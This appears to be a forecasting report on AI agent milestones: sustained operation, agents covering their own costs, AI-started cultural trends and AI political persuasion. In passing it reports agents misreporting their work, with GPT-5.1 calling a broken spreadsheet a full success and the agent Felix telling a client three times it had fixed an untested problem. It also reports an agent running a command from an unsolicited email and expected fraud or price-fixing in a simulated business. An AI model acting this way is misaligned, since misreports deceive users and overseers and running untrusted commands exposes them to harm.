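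Six agents published detailed forecasts. The group also tried to collect its forecasts in a shared spreadsheet, but after three days of software problems it had not produced one that most of the agents could open. GPT-5 lost 79 minutes to an invisible character in a script. That was about a third of a day's work, because the agents ran for only about four hours a day, or 20 hours that week. Near the end, GPT-5.1 declared the spreadsheet a full success, while four other agents got an error page when they tried to open it. Nobody seems to have stepped in to fix it.

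Claude Sonnet 4.5's account of the week, which AI Digest warns may contain inaccuracies, attributes the agents' difficulties to the interfaces rather than to their intelligence. DeepSeek-V3.2's results give this some support. It could use only text commands, yet it joined late and published without much trouble while others struggled with windows and menus. Still, a sensible employee would probably have given up on the spreadsheet, which wasn't part of the assignment, after losing the first afternoon to it.

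The Pokémon runs lasted longer than a village goal, but the game supplies the goal and its rules never change. Cotra's forecast allowed only a generic scaffold, with no more hand-holding than in the earlier public project *Claude Plays Pokémon*, and she judged that the models had met the forecast. She doesn't mention whether anyone restarted the models or got them unstuck. Opus 4.7 didn't fail in the end, but it was extremely slow. Slowness only made the game take longer, but an agent running a business would lose its customers if it took weeks to notice a supplier's mistake.

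### What would count as sustained operation?

A forecasting question about sustained operation must specify a duration, what help people may give, and a measure of success. The three candidates below are ordered from most repeatable to most realistic.

| Duration | Permitted help | Success measure | Best current run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, 20 times | None | Every run ends with more than $500 and without fraud or price-fixing | Might pass on money, and would probably fail on conduct |
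| Four weeks of open goals, 40 hours a week, with a new goal each week | One message at the start of each week | Independent judges rate the results at least as highly as a competent freelancer's in three weeks out of four | AI Village: one 20-hour week, with the main goal met and the spreadsheet lost |
| 90 days running a real shop | Physical work that the agent orders, and ordinary messages from customers and suppliers | At least 95% of orders correct, accurate accounts, and no rescues | Project Vend: fails, because staff had to correct it |

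Twenty simulated runs are necessary because an average can hide a failed run. Four runs that end with $12,000 and one that ends with nothing average $9,600, which looks like a healthy business. Twenty successes out of 20 would show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 86% of the time, while five out of five would show only that it succeeds at least 55% of the time.

In the real shop, it's hard to decide what counts as a rescue. Carrying boxes at the agent's request shouldn't count, because the agent has no body, but mentioning the onion law should, even if it takes one sentence, because that is the agent's own job. Restarting a frozen program should also count, unless the agent noticed the problem and arranged the restart itself. The organisers would have to publish a log of every human action, because it's easy to forget small corrections when a run has gone well.

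Ninety days without a rescue would not prove that an agent rarely needs one. If rescues happen at random, an agent that needs one every 30 days on average still has about a 5% chance of getting through 90 days without any. Showing that an agent can usually go a year without help would take about three years with one shop, or three months with a dozen shops. The three-month test would miss problems that build up slowly, such as notes that become more muddled every month. None of these criteria requires the agent to earn enough to pay for its own computing, which would be a harder test.

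## Can an AI agent pay for its own running costs?

An AI agent pays for itself when its earnings cover what it spends on computing and services. No publicly documented agent seems to have kept this up without a person directing the work. In 2026, several agents told to support themselves earned almost nothing. An agent called Felix took in far more than its computing cost, but its owner set the strategy and approved the plans.

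### Runway and break-even

An agent's runway is the number of days its money will last:

runway = money in hand / (daily costs − daily income).

Suppose a hypothetical agent has $600, spends $20 a day and earns $5 a day. Its balance falls by $15 a day, so its money lasts 40 days. If it earned $19 a day, the money would last 600 days. At $20 a day, its balance would stop falling and the agent would support itself. Each extra dollar of daily income adds more time as the agent approaches this point. Going from $5 to $6 a day adds about three days, while going from $18 to $19 adds 300.

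The formula uses averages, but real income is uneven. If the agent started the month with $200 and one customer paid it $600 at the end of each month, its average income would match its costs, but it would run out of money on the tenth day.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can acquire and spend the resources it needs to keep operating, without ongoing human participation. Their break-even condition is that expected revenue at least equals operating costs, including model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Expected revenue can mislead, though. An agent with a 1% chance of earning $100,000 this month and no other income has an expected revenue of $1,000. That covers $600 of costs, but the agent will almost certainly go broke. (The full definition also requires an agent to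 be able to move or copy itself between computers, which some forecasters ask about separately.)

An agent can also look self-supporting because of what its owner counts. These are the monthly accounts of another invented agent:

| | As the owner reports them | With everything counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $200 | $200 |
| Donations | $300 | – |
| Rise in the price of a crypto token it holds | $200 | – |
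| **Income** | **$700** | **$200** |
| Model calls and server | $450 | $450 |
| Computing paid for with free credits | – | $200 |
| Ten hours of the owner's work at $30 | – | $300 |
| **Costs** | **$450** | **$950** |
| **Balance** | **+$250** | **−$750** |

Free credits only postpone a cost. The token's price depends mostly on what other speculators will pay, and the agent might not be able to sell at that price. Donations are harder to classify, because most people would call a busker who lives on them self-supporting. But people often give to an agent because the experiment is new, and they would presumably give less if thousands of agents were asking. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* treats Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received a $50,000 donation and then gained from a meme coin, as proof that an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

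Unpaid human work is the easiest item to miss in an agent's accounts. *I gave my AI agent $50* describes an agent called Earendel that had to earn $750 for its own computer. On the first day, its pay-what-you-want pack of AI prompts brought in $3.55 from one person. The next day, a Reddit post by the agent's owner drew more than 200,000 views, and the number of paying customers rose to eight. The owner declares the experiment a success in the headline, but a business would normally have to pay for advertising like that.

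### Tests with a dollar target

The best-known test comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), he proposed telling an AI to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The AI would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing. A person would still give approval at various points, open a bank account and sign documents.

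He didn't specify whether the $1 million is revenue or profit. A shop that keeps 10% of its sales as profit would have to sell $10 million worth of goods to make $1 million. Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* is a market version of the test that uses net income. Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* is a separate question in which the AI starts with much less money.

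| Clause | Suleyman's test | Manifold's version of it | The $10,000 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | At most $100,000 | At most $100 |
| Target | "Make $1 million" | Net income of at least $1 million | Earnings above $10,000 |
| Time | A few months | 12 months, with a report by August 2026 | Any length, before 2026 |
| Source of income | A retail web platform | A retail web platform | Anything voluntary except trading, betting and the like |
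| Instructions | The goal above | The goal above | As abstract as "go and earn money" |
| Human help | Approvals, a bank account, signatures | Hired people and volunteers, if the AI makes the final decisions, and legally required acts by the owner | No direct intervention, but hired people and legally required acts are fine |
| Cost of computing | Not mentioned | Presumably deducted | Not mentioned |

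Traders on the $10,000 question found gaps in the rules. One asked whether it would count if 100 AIs placed sports bets and one of them won $10,000. At fair odds, an AI that bets $100 has a 1% chance of ending up with $10,000, so at least one of the 100 would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The question's author ruled this out because agents acting at random could do it. When a commenter asked about an agent that steals the money in a hack, the author replied that the transaction has to be voluntary.

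Another comment asked whether a human could sign contracts when the law requires one, and to what extent the AI could hire people. The author answered "Yes", which allows human signatures but leaves the extent of hiring unclear. An AI could apparently hire a manager to run the whole business, and traders would then have to argue about who had earned the money. Manifold's version of Suleyman's test addresses this by requiring the AI to make or approve the decisions, but it also allows volunteers, so unpaid people could do much of the work.

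It is also unclear whether the $100 in the $10,000 question has to cover computing. If it does, an agent that costs $15 a day to run has less than a week to start earning. Otherwise, an owner could spend $20,000 on model calls to earn $10,000, and the question would still resolve "yes".

In December 2025, shortly before the deadline, Manifold traders put the chance at 11%. It isn't clear how the market resolved, but no publicly documented agent seems to have met its rules in time.

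Suleyman has been more optimistic about his own test. In 2023 he thought something like it could be as little as two years away. In January 2026 he restated it with the condition that the AI make the money legally (Agarwal, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, 2026). In February he expected models to pass it within the year (Stellar Moments, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission*, 2026). Nobody seems to have documented a pass yet. Forecasters were doubtful in early 2025, when the forecast on Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* was 16% for a pass before 2030, and Manifold's thinly traded version stood at 15% for August 2026.

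A dollar target doesn't measure self-support well. An agent that earned $20 a day and spent $15 would support itself, but it would earn only $7,300 in a year and miss the $10,000 target. Suleyman wanted to know whether an AI could have a large effect on the economy, and a large dollar target makes more sense for that purpose.

### Six agents with $600 each

*OpenLife* (2026) describes the most detailed attempt so far. Researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus one small model on a local machine. Each agent started with $600, and none earned enough to keep itself running before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

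The best-known of the six is Sami, which runs on Claude and publishes its own accounts, which confirm the starting sum. According to Sami's *$600 to Live* (2026), the money was meant to last thirty days, after which the agent would have to earn its living or shut down. At first a scheduler woke it every five minutes, so in one night it spent 85 cents of its one-dollar daily budget recording that it was going back to sleep.

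After four days, Sami had about $540 left and no income. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (2026) puts Sami's costs at $12–15 a day but says it needed to earn $24 a day to break even. Sami seems to have divided $540 by the 23 days that remained, which gives the amount it could spend each day. It needed to earn only $12–15 a day to break even, and with no income its money would have lasted 36–45 days.

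Sami's later totals are less reliable. Its post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* reports a budget of $30 a day, and $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30. But the initial $600 plus the allowance described in *OpenLife* comes to only about $1,100 by day 79. On day 58, *What $15 a Day Buys You* calculated the spending as 58 times $15, or $870. On day 75, *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* already put the total at $2,370, which would mean Sami had spent about $88 a day since day 58. None of these totals seems to be based on measured spending. The conclusion doesn't depend much on which total is right, since $50 is about 5% of $1,100 and 2% of $2,370.

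The $50 is doubtful evidence of self-support. Sami earned it by building a bot for an early client, but the researchers evidently don't count this payment, because they describe a later $5 sale as the first income any of the agents earned "outside any task assigned by us". A stranger paid the $5 on day 85 for a collection of Sami's essays. Sami had written in *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars* that the purpose of the sale was proof of a transaction more than the money. At $15 a day, the $5 covered eight hours of running costs.

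Sami kept running through the spring because people paid its bills, and there is no good evidence that it has supported itself since. The researchers changed the agents' instructions and software during the run, and in June they were still paying for all six. A more impressive version of the story spread in August. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relied on a single thread on X and reported that the researchers had abandoned the agents, five had run out of money and shut down, and Sami had survived on its earnings. Some of the other five may have stopped by August.

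### Plenty of sellers

Kai, another agent built on Claude, started on 2 February 2026 with a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency. Its owner told it to cover its costs or eventually shut down. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) reports that Kai had earned nothing after twelve days. It had built an email service for AI agents, but no one else used it. It had also signed up for sites where agents bid for small jobs. On one of them, the few paid jobs offered $1–15 and attracted 50 to more than 180 proposals each. If all bidders had an equal chance, a bid against 180 rivals for a $15 job would be worth about eight cents, before subtracting the cost of writing it.

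The most careful measurement comes from a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where people raise money for projects. In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent a server, a wallet with 21.5 USDC (a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit) and the job of paying its own running costs. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC. The developer checked the balance on the public blockchain after catching an error in a spreadsheet.

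The agent had earned $1.11, while the server cost an estimated $10 a day. The proposal puts the shortfall at roughly 125 times, but a month at that price costs about $300, or 270 times what the agent earned.

The agent made 50 submissions for bounties, which are rewards for completing a posted task. None were rejected, and two won first place, one against 128 people, so the work wasn't obviously bad. All of the agent's income came from bounties posted by humans. It never sold anything, and the developer's twelve small programs on another marketplace had no users.

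The developer then counted the buyers on x402, a payment network meant for agents. The network had 15,155 listings and about $32,000 of sales in 30 days, 68% of which went through a single gift-card service. The median listing earned two cents a month. Without the gift cards, the network's sales would cover the server costs of only about 34 such agents. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering services but had never recorded a contract.

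### An agent that made money

Felix is the strongest candidate for an agent that has paid its own running costs. The writer Nat Eliason gave it $1,000 to start a business in early 2026, and it made $14,718 in its first three weeks, according to Yang (2026). By the spring its products had brought in $177,417, The Next New Thing reports. OpenClaw Report, an unsigned site, puts running costs at about $1,500 a month. Sales would easily have covered costs several times higher.

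Much of the early money came from people interested in agents like Felix. The AI Daily Brief (2026) reports revenue of about $78,000 in 30 days, of which $41,000 came from a $29 guide to hiring an AI. Felix also received cryptocurrency. Eliason said on the podcast Bankless that somebody else had launched a token for Felix and directed the fees to the agent. The $177,417 seems to exclude this income, so the business doesn't depend on speculation to cover its costs.

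Felix depends on Eliason. When The Next New Thing asked how autonomous it was, Felix answered, "I still need him for every hard judgment call." Eliason writes the plan and approves or changes it every morning. If he doesn't check in, Felix keeps working on the previous day's priorities. Felix once told a paying client three times that it had fixed a problem, without testing the fix, and Eliason then had to write a checklist to prevent a repeat. Felix's account of itself may be wrong, but it is much less flattering than the advertising.

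Paying Eliason $10,000 a month for his work would still have left a healthy profit. So Felix shows that an agent can do much of the work in a profitable business, but not that it could have built or run the business alone. It would not meet the terms of the $10,000 question because it started with $1,000 and had regular human direction. Its sales were also well short of Suleyman's $1 million target.

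Some agents will probably do well by luck. Many people have presumably given an agent some money and told it to start a business, and the agents that fail usually attract less attention. The $10,000 question excludes betting to limit the role of luck, but a product can also go viral by chance.

### Weak agents or closed markets?

The failures have two obvious explanations. The agents may be bad at business, or the markets may not let them do any.

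Platforms made it harder for Sami to earn money. GitHub banned the agent's account on its seventh day, according to Sami's *Week 1* (2026). The blogging site dev.to banned it after about a month of writing, and Zenn, a Japanese equivalent, suspended it. Neither gave a reason. One site required 1,000 followers before it would offer any work. Sami sent a job application from a free email account and reported that such emails land in spam. The agent also couldn't register on ordinary freelance sites because it had no bank account or identity document. *OpenLife* also lists phone verification and CAPTCHAs as obstacles, since both are built for human users.

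The bans are partly evidence of poor judgement by Sami. In its first week it published 32 articles and sent three pieces of code to one project within 20 minutes. A person who did that might also lose an account, and Sami itself guessed that GitHub had flagged it for behaving like a bot. However, a bank that requires a passport would reject an agent regardless of its judgement.

The agents also made mistakes that the platforms didn't cause. Kai posted more than 25 comments in a day, got no response and didn't stop to ask why. It also overlooked deadlines in its own financial plan. Another of the six OpenLife agents accepted a software key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. Sami needed help with a fairly basic part of running a publication, choosing a subject that readers might want. Its news summaries got up to three views each until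 a person suggested that it write about itself, and its next article got more than 200.

Access to customers isn't enough either. The agent in Anthropic's Project Vend had a shop and willing customers but still lost money in the first phase.

*OpenLife* argues that a language model can competently solve a problem it is given, but is markedly worse at finding the problems whose solutions would keep it running. Most of the evidence fits this. The agent in the Manifund experiment did well on tasks that people had posted, and Felix does well within a plan that Eliason has approved. The other agents ended up in marketplaces with hardly any buyers partly because of closed platforms, but poor judgement probably kept them there longer than necessary. Kai took twelve days to conclude that it should look for human customers.

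These agents mostly used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and agents using newer models may make better choices. But competing agents can use the same models. If thousands of agents can do a job equally well, its price will tend to fall towards the cost of computing, so a more capable agent won't necessarily cover its costs more easily.

The developer of the Manifund agent admits that one agent run by one person can't separate the two explanations. Comparing Felix with Sami and Kai doesn't settle it either, because Felix had both better access to customers and much more human direction. A better experiment would start copies of one agent under four conditions: with verified accounts and an introduction to customers, with regular business advice, with both, or with neither. If access alone were enough, closed markets would be the main problem. Researchers could also give some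 competent people $600, a new pseudonym and no bank account, and see how many could earn $15 a day within a month. Nobody seems to have tried this.

Forecasters could estimate when an agent will first cover its running costs for 180 days by selling goods or services to customers who have no connection with its owner. Donations, credits and gains on tokens wouldn't count as income, and costs would include all human work at market rates, except legally required signatures. The owner would have to publish the accounts, and to announce the attempt in advance so that people could count failures too.

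## Has an AI started a cultural trend?

No AI is known to have started a cultural trend without people choosing or promoting its idea. The closest candidate is AlphaGo, which beat a top Go professional in 2016, because its unusual moves changed how people play the game. Better-known cases, such as the religion that appeared on Moltbook, probably involved much more human help.

### Five parts of the claim

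Suppose a chatbot suggests serving soup in wine glasses. A user posts a photo of the result, and by autumn restaurants in ten cities are serving soup this way. Before crediting the chatbot with the trend, we should check five things.

| Part | What it requires | Evidence in the soup case |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The AI came up with the idea | The chat log, and no earlier photos of soup in wine glasses |
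| Independence | No person picked out the idea or pushed it | How many other suggestions the user rejected, and whether anyone paid for promotion |
| Uptake | People copied it | Menus from restaurants with no connection to the user |
| Persistence | It outlasted the first burst of attention | Menus a year later |
| Counterfactual | It would not have spread anyway | Whether the fashion also appeared where nobody had seen the photo |

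Independence is hard to define because people who start trends also have help. A singer who starts a fashion may have a stylist and a record company, and everyone who copies the singer makes a choice too. Under a fair rule, the public could adopt and share an AI's idea as they would a person's, but the AI's owner couldn't select, edit or advertise it. Deciding how much of a result is due to the AI and how much to the people around it is the problem of attribution. For example, if a user asked for 200 ideas and posted the best one, much of the result would be due to the user's taste.

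The hardest part to prove is that the trend would not have started without the photo, because nobody can rerun the year without it. Timing gives some evidence. If restaurants were already serving desserts in wine glasses before the photo appeared, they may well have started serving soup that way without it.

A forecasting question could build these parts into its rules, though nobody seems to have asked one that does. The owner of an agent would announce the agent's accounts in advance and publish everything it posted, unedited. The agent would pass if at least 10,000 people with no connection to the owner copied one of its ideas and people were still copying it six months later. Judges would also search for earlier examples of the idea.

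### Inventing, spreading and ranking

*Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, describes culture as evolving through variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that different ideas and practices exist, transmission passes them from one person to another, and selection makes some more common than others.

Machines can take part in any of these. An image generator that draws an avocado-shaped armchair adds variation. A chatbot that explains an old recipe transmits it, and a recommendation algorithm affects selection when it shows one song to millions of people and another to almost nobody.

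To start a trend, an AI has to create the new thing that spreads. If a teenager invents a dance and a video app's algorithm makes it famous, the algorithm didn't start the trend, even if it mattered more to the dance's success than the teenager did. An AI can also influence people without starting a trend, for instance by changing someone's opinion in a conversation.

AlphaGo did supply something new. In its second game against Lee Sedol, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and its unusual style probably came from the self-play. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research that used a similar program to rate professional players' decisions. Decision quality barely improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began making moves that differed from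 both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's.

The long flat stretch before 2016 is good evidence that this change wouldn't have happened when it did without AI. The rating method may somewhat favour players who copy the style of such programs. But the programs are much stronger than any human, so most of the improvement is probably real.

People organised and publicised the match, but the program chose its own moves. Other players had an obvious reason to copy moves that won. Songs, jokes and fashions have no such objective test, so their spread depends more on promotion.

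### Good enough for the charts

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of producing a song good enough for the US Top 40 by about 2027 and a book good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list by about 2049.

Because the survey asked about feasibility, an AI could meet either standard with a work that nobody releases. Chart positions also depend on marketing, the artist's fame and what else comes out that week, so an excellent song may sell nothing. A mediocre song may still chart if the chart is small. In 2025 a virtual act called Breaking Rust reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart with an AI-generated song, "Walk My Walk", according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). A song needed only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart.

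"Rubberz" is a more serious hit. It came out under the name of Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper who already had an audience as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia. By early August 2026 it had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, according to Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026). Flexin and his producer, Purps On The Beat, had denied that it was AI-generated.

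Another producer, Medasin, then showed how easily the music app Treblo could imitate the song's vocals. He also pointed out that the name of one audio snippet contained "Sonauto", the app's former name. Flexin published the song's separate tracks to prove that he had made it, but Medasin showed that software can split any finished song into such tracks. Treblo's detection tool rated the song "Very likely Treblo". The company says the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000, but it benefits from being associated with a hit.

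Days later, Flexin admitted using AI but said it had nothing to do with the recording process (Catlin, 2026, *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*). Medasin thinks Flexin layered his own voice over the app's output to make the song seem human-made. AI clearly helped make "Rubberz", but we don't know how much of the song it produced. Either way, people decided to release the song, put a known name on it and defended it for months.

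In Australia, a producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums reached number two on a top-20 chart of Australian singles. It had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 by late August, according to the Associated Press' *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). But people had written the song and made it famous decades earlier.

### What labels and rules do to the result

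Knowing that a song is AI-generated can raise or lower its sales. Curiosity may help, as it did for the 1984 book by the program Racter, but some listeners will avoid the song. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, reports that people who submitted AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks labelled about a third of those tracks as human-made. This suggests that many of them expect to lose listeners if they label their tracks honestly, though some may just have been careless.

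We can't tell from "Rubberz" which effect is stronger. Its makers denied using AI while it climbed the chart, but the accusations also gave it publicity. A better test would be to play the same unfamiliar song to three random groups of listeners, telling one group that AI made it, another that a person made it, and the third nothing about its origin. Differences between the groups' ratings would show the effect of the label, and the third group's ratings could be compared with those of recent Top 40 songs.

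New chart rules will exclude some AI songs that are popular enough to chart. From 31 August 2026, Australia's official charts exclude wholly AI-generated tracks. A track is eligible only if people wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. In July, the international recording industry federation had issued principles requiring charting tracks to be "substantially human made". If Billboard adopts a similar rule, an AI could write songs as popular as any in the Top 40 and never appear there.

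A rule like this is also hard to enforce. The Hypebot guest essay *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that new labelling and chart rules check for AI in the recording but not in the songwriting. Australia's rule does cover songwriting, but if a band records a chorus that a chatbot wrote, the band may be the only people who know.

In 2026, the song task is probably feasible or nearly so. A largely AI-generated track apparently reached number 58, and the difference between 58 and 40 may depend more on promotion than quality. But "Rubberz" had help from a known rapper, and no AI-generated song seems to have entered the US Top 40 since. The book task is harder to judge because an author who used AI as a ghostwriter might not admit it, but there doesn't seem to be a known case of a mainly AI-written novel on the *New York Times* list.

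### The crazes on Moltbook

On 1 February 2026, a few days after Moltbook opened, Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that conversation on the site was "derived from and driven by AI agents, rather than people" (*Into the mist*). Agents there had posted about being conscious, written manifestos against humanity, and founded "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about crustaceans.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to work out which accounts people were steering from the timing of their activity, using 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents. Agents on Moltbook ran on software called OpenClaw, which woke them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, but its owner can tell it to post at any time.

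Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5% were classed as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced.

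Li then used keywords to find the first post about each of six viral phenomena: consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages and the phrase "my human". Three of these posts came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account whose timing fell in the middle range, and two from accounts with too few posts to classify. None of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent.

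That finding is weaker than it sounds. Even if timing were unrelated to who started a craze, there would be a 29% chance (0.735⁴) that none of the four classifiable accounts fell in the autonomous group. The first post to contain a keyword also isn't necessarily the one that others copied. The keywords for consciousness included "existence" and "awareness", which could appear in many unrelated posts.

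Li's main check on the method also has a problem. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours after the security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that these accounts came back first because people were directly involved.

But the shutdown makes a returning account look irregular. An agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours would score about 1.5, well inside the human-influenced group. Li's description of the calculation doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Li's second version, dated five days after the first and covering 226,938 posts, also measured timing within separate three-day periods. Just after the restart, 47.9% of active accounts looked autonomous. Li attributes this to autonomous agents coming back before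 people did, which contradicts the paper's main check.

Some of the supporting evidence disappeared in the larger dataset too. In the first version, accounts with irregular timing were more likely to post promotional content and to have owners with no followers on X. In the second, neither the content nor the owners were significantly linked to timing, although Li had to use a cruder measure of content.

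Other research suggests that irregular timing may not mean a human is involved. *Form Without Function* (2026) found irregular timing in 99 of 100 very active Moltbook agents. The busiest had a median of 0.012 seconds between actions, which no person could manage by hand.

Even when an agent posts automatically, its ideas may come from a person. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, according to *Autoreflection* (2026). It posted mostly about how agents can trust one another, and its job was to build its user a security tool for agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people also write the files that define each agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits. Some owners control these closely, while others probably leave the agent a lot of freedom.

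The best evidence of human involvement comes from Moltbook's accounts and posts, not from timing. Li recounts that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that the security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. People therefore probably started or staged much of what made Moltbook famous, but we can't tell whether they started any particular craze.

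There is also little sign that ideas spread well among the agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026) traces a message that asked agents to post in a certain forum and to repeat the invitation in all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate produced most of the posts. A trend needs new adopters to recruit others, but although some other agents followed the instructions, nobody seems to have picked up the message from those agents. Posting died down when the seven accounts stopped. Crustafarianism also declined, from 0.51% of posts before the shutdown to 0.18% afterwards.

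### Truth Terminal, step by step

Truth Terminal, the chatbot that received a $50,000 donation, has a better claim to originality than most of Moltbook. People took part in every step of turning its meme into a cryptocurrency in 2024, a process that Protein's *Sentient Memes* briefly describes.

| Step | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Two models talk | Produced a meme in their conversation | Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set up the conversation and prompted the models to explore their curiosity |
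| A bot | Learned from a paper about the project | Ayrey co-wrote the paper, trained the bot and put it on X |
| A mock religion | Preached it in post after post | Ayrey ran the bot, which was only "semi-autonomous", and people on X followed it |
| A donation | Attracted a rich reader | The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin |
| A memecoin | Influenced the coin's creation | Somebody launched Goatseus Maximus, and traders raised its total value to as much as $700 million |

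The models apparently invented the religion without being asked, though they based it partly on an old internet shock image, as the coin's name suggests. Reusing old material shouldn't disqualify them, because people do the same when they make memes. The bigger problem is whether the AI acted independently. Ayrey turned one result of an open-ended conversation into a public character, and it is unclear from the term "semi-autonomous" how many of its posts he chose or approved.

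The $700 million also exaggerates the uptake. A coin's total value is its latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so a few buyers can add millions to it while spending far less. But Protein describes a wave of imitators, including a fund run partly by AI and an AI musician with its own token. People were copying the idea of an AI character with a coin attached, which is closer to a trend than one coin's price.

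### How the cases score

| Case | Origin | Independence | Uptake | Persistence | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's moves | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| "Walk My Walk" | Probably | No | Slight | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Rubberz" | Partly | No | Yes | Months | Unclear |
| AI version of "Like a Prayer" | No | No | Yes | Months | Unclear |
| Crustafarianism | Unclear | Probably not | Mostly as a news story | No | Unclear |
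| Truth Terminal's religion and coin | Mostly | No | Yes | Months at least | Unclear |

On a generous reading, the songs get credit for uptake because people listened to them. To start a musical trend, "Rubberz" would have to lead other musicians to copy its sound, and a chart position doesn't measure that.

AlphaGo does not clearly pass the test of independence because its developers chose the game, staged the match and publicised it widely. It would be strange to hold this against the moves themselves, since a human champion's moves also become famous through publicised matches. If a new style of play counts as a cultural trend, one could reasonably say that an AI started one in 2016. But there has not yet been a case of an AI launching a fashion, a joke or a kind of music without its owner's help.

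## How strongly can AI change what people believe and say?

Leading AI models can move a person's view of a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale in a text conversation of about 15 minutes. Trained debaters and professional canvassers change views less in the same format. Most of the change disappears within months. AI has also changed how some people talk, although nobody planned this and the known effect is limited to a small number of words.

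Changing what people believe and say is a different milestone from starting a trend. With a trend, nobody can check what would have happened without the AI. In a persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to talk with a persuasive AI and others to a control group, which often chats about something neutral. The difference between the groups gives the size of the effect, and a later survey shows how long it lasts. But researchers recruit and pay the participants, whereas a trend has to attract attention by itself.

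### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. That average could reflect small shifts by everyone or large shifts by a few people, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed their minds.

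The researchers also tested different instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction to be persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing. Training could matter more than size, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

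In one training method, a second model learned to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the weaker version of GPT-4o. So people without much computing power could probably build a persuasive chatbot too.

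Personal information about the listener added only 0.4 points. An earlier experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to show a much larger benefit. When GPT-4 had personal information about its debate opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81% higher than with a human debater. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly better than people.

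To show that the personal information helped, though, the researchers had to compare GPT-4 with and without it. They originally reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the p-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. The benefit of tailoring is probably small, at least for political arguments between strangers.

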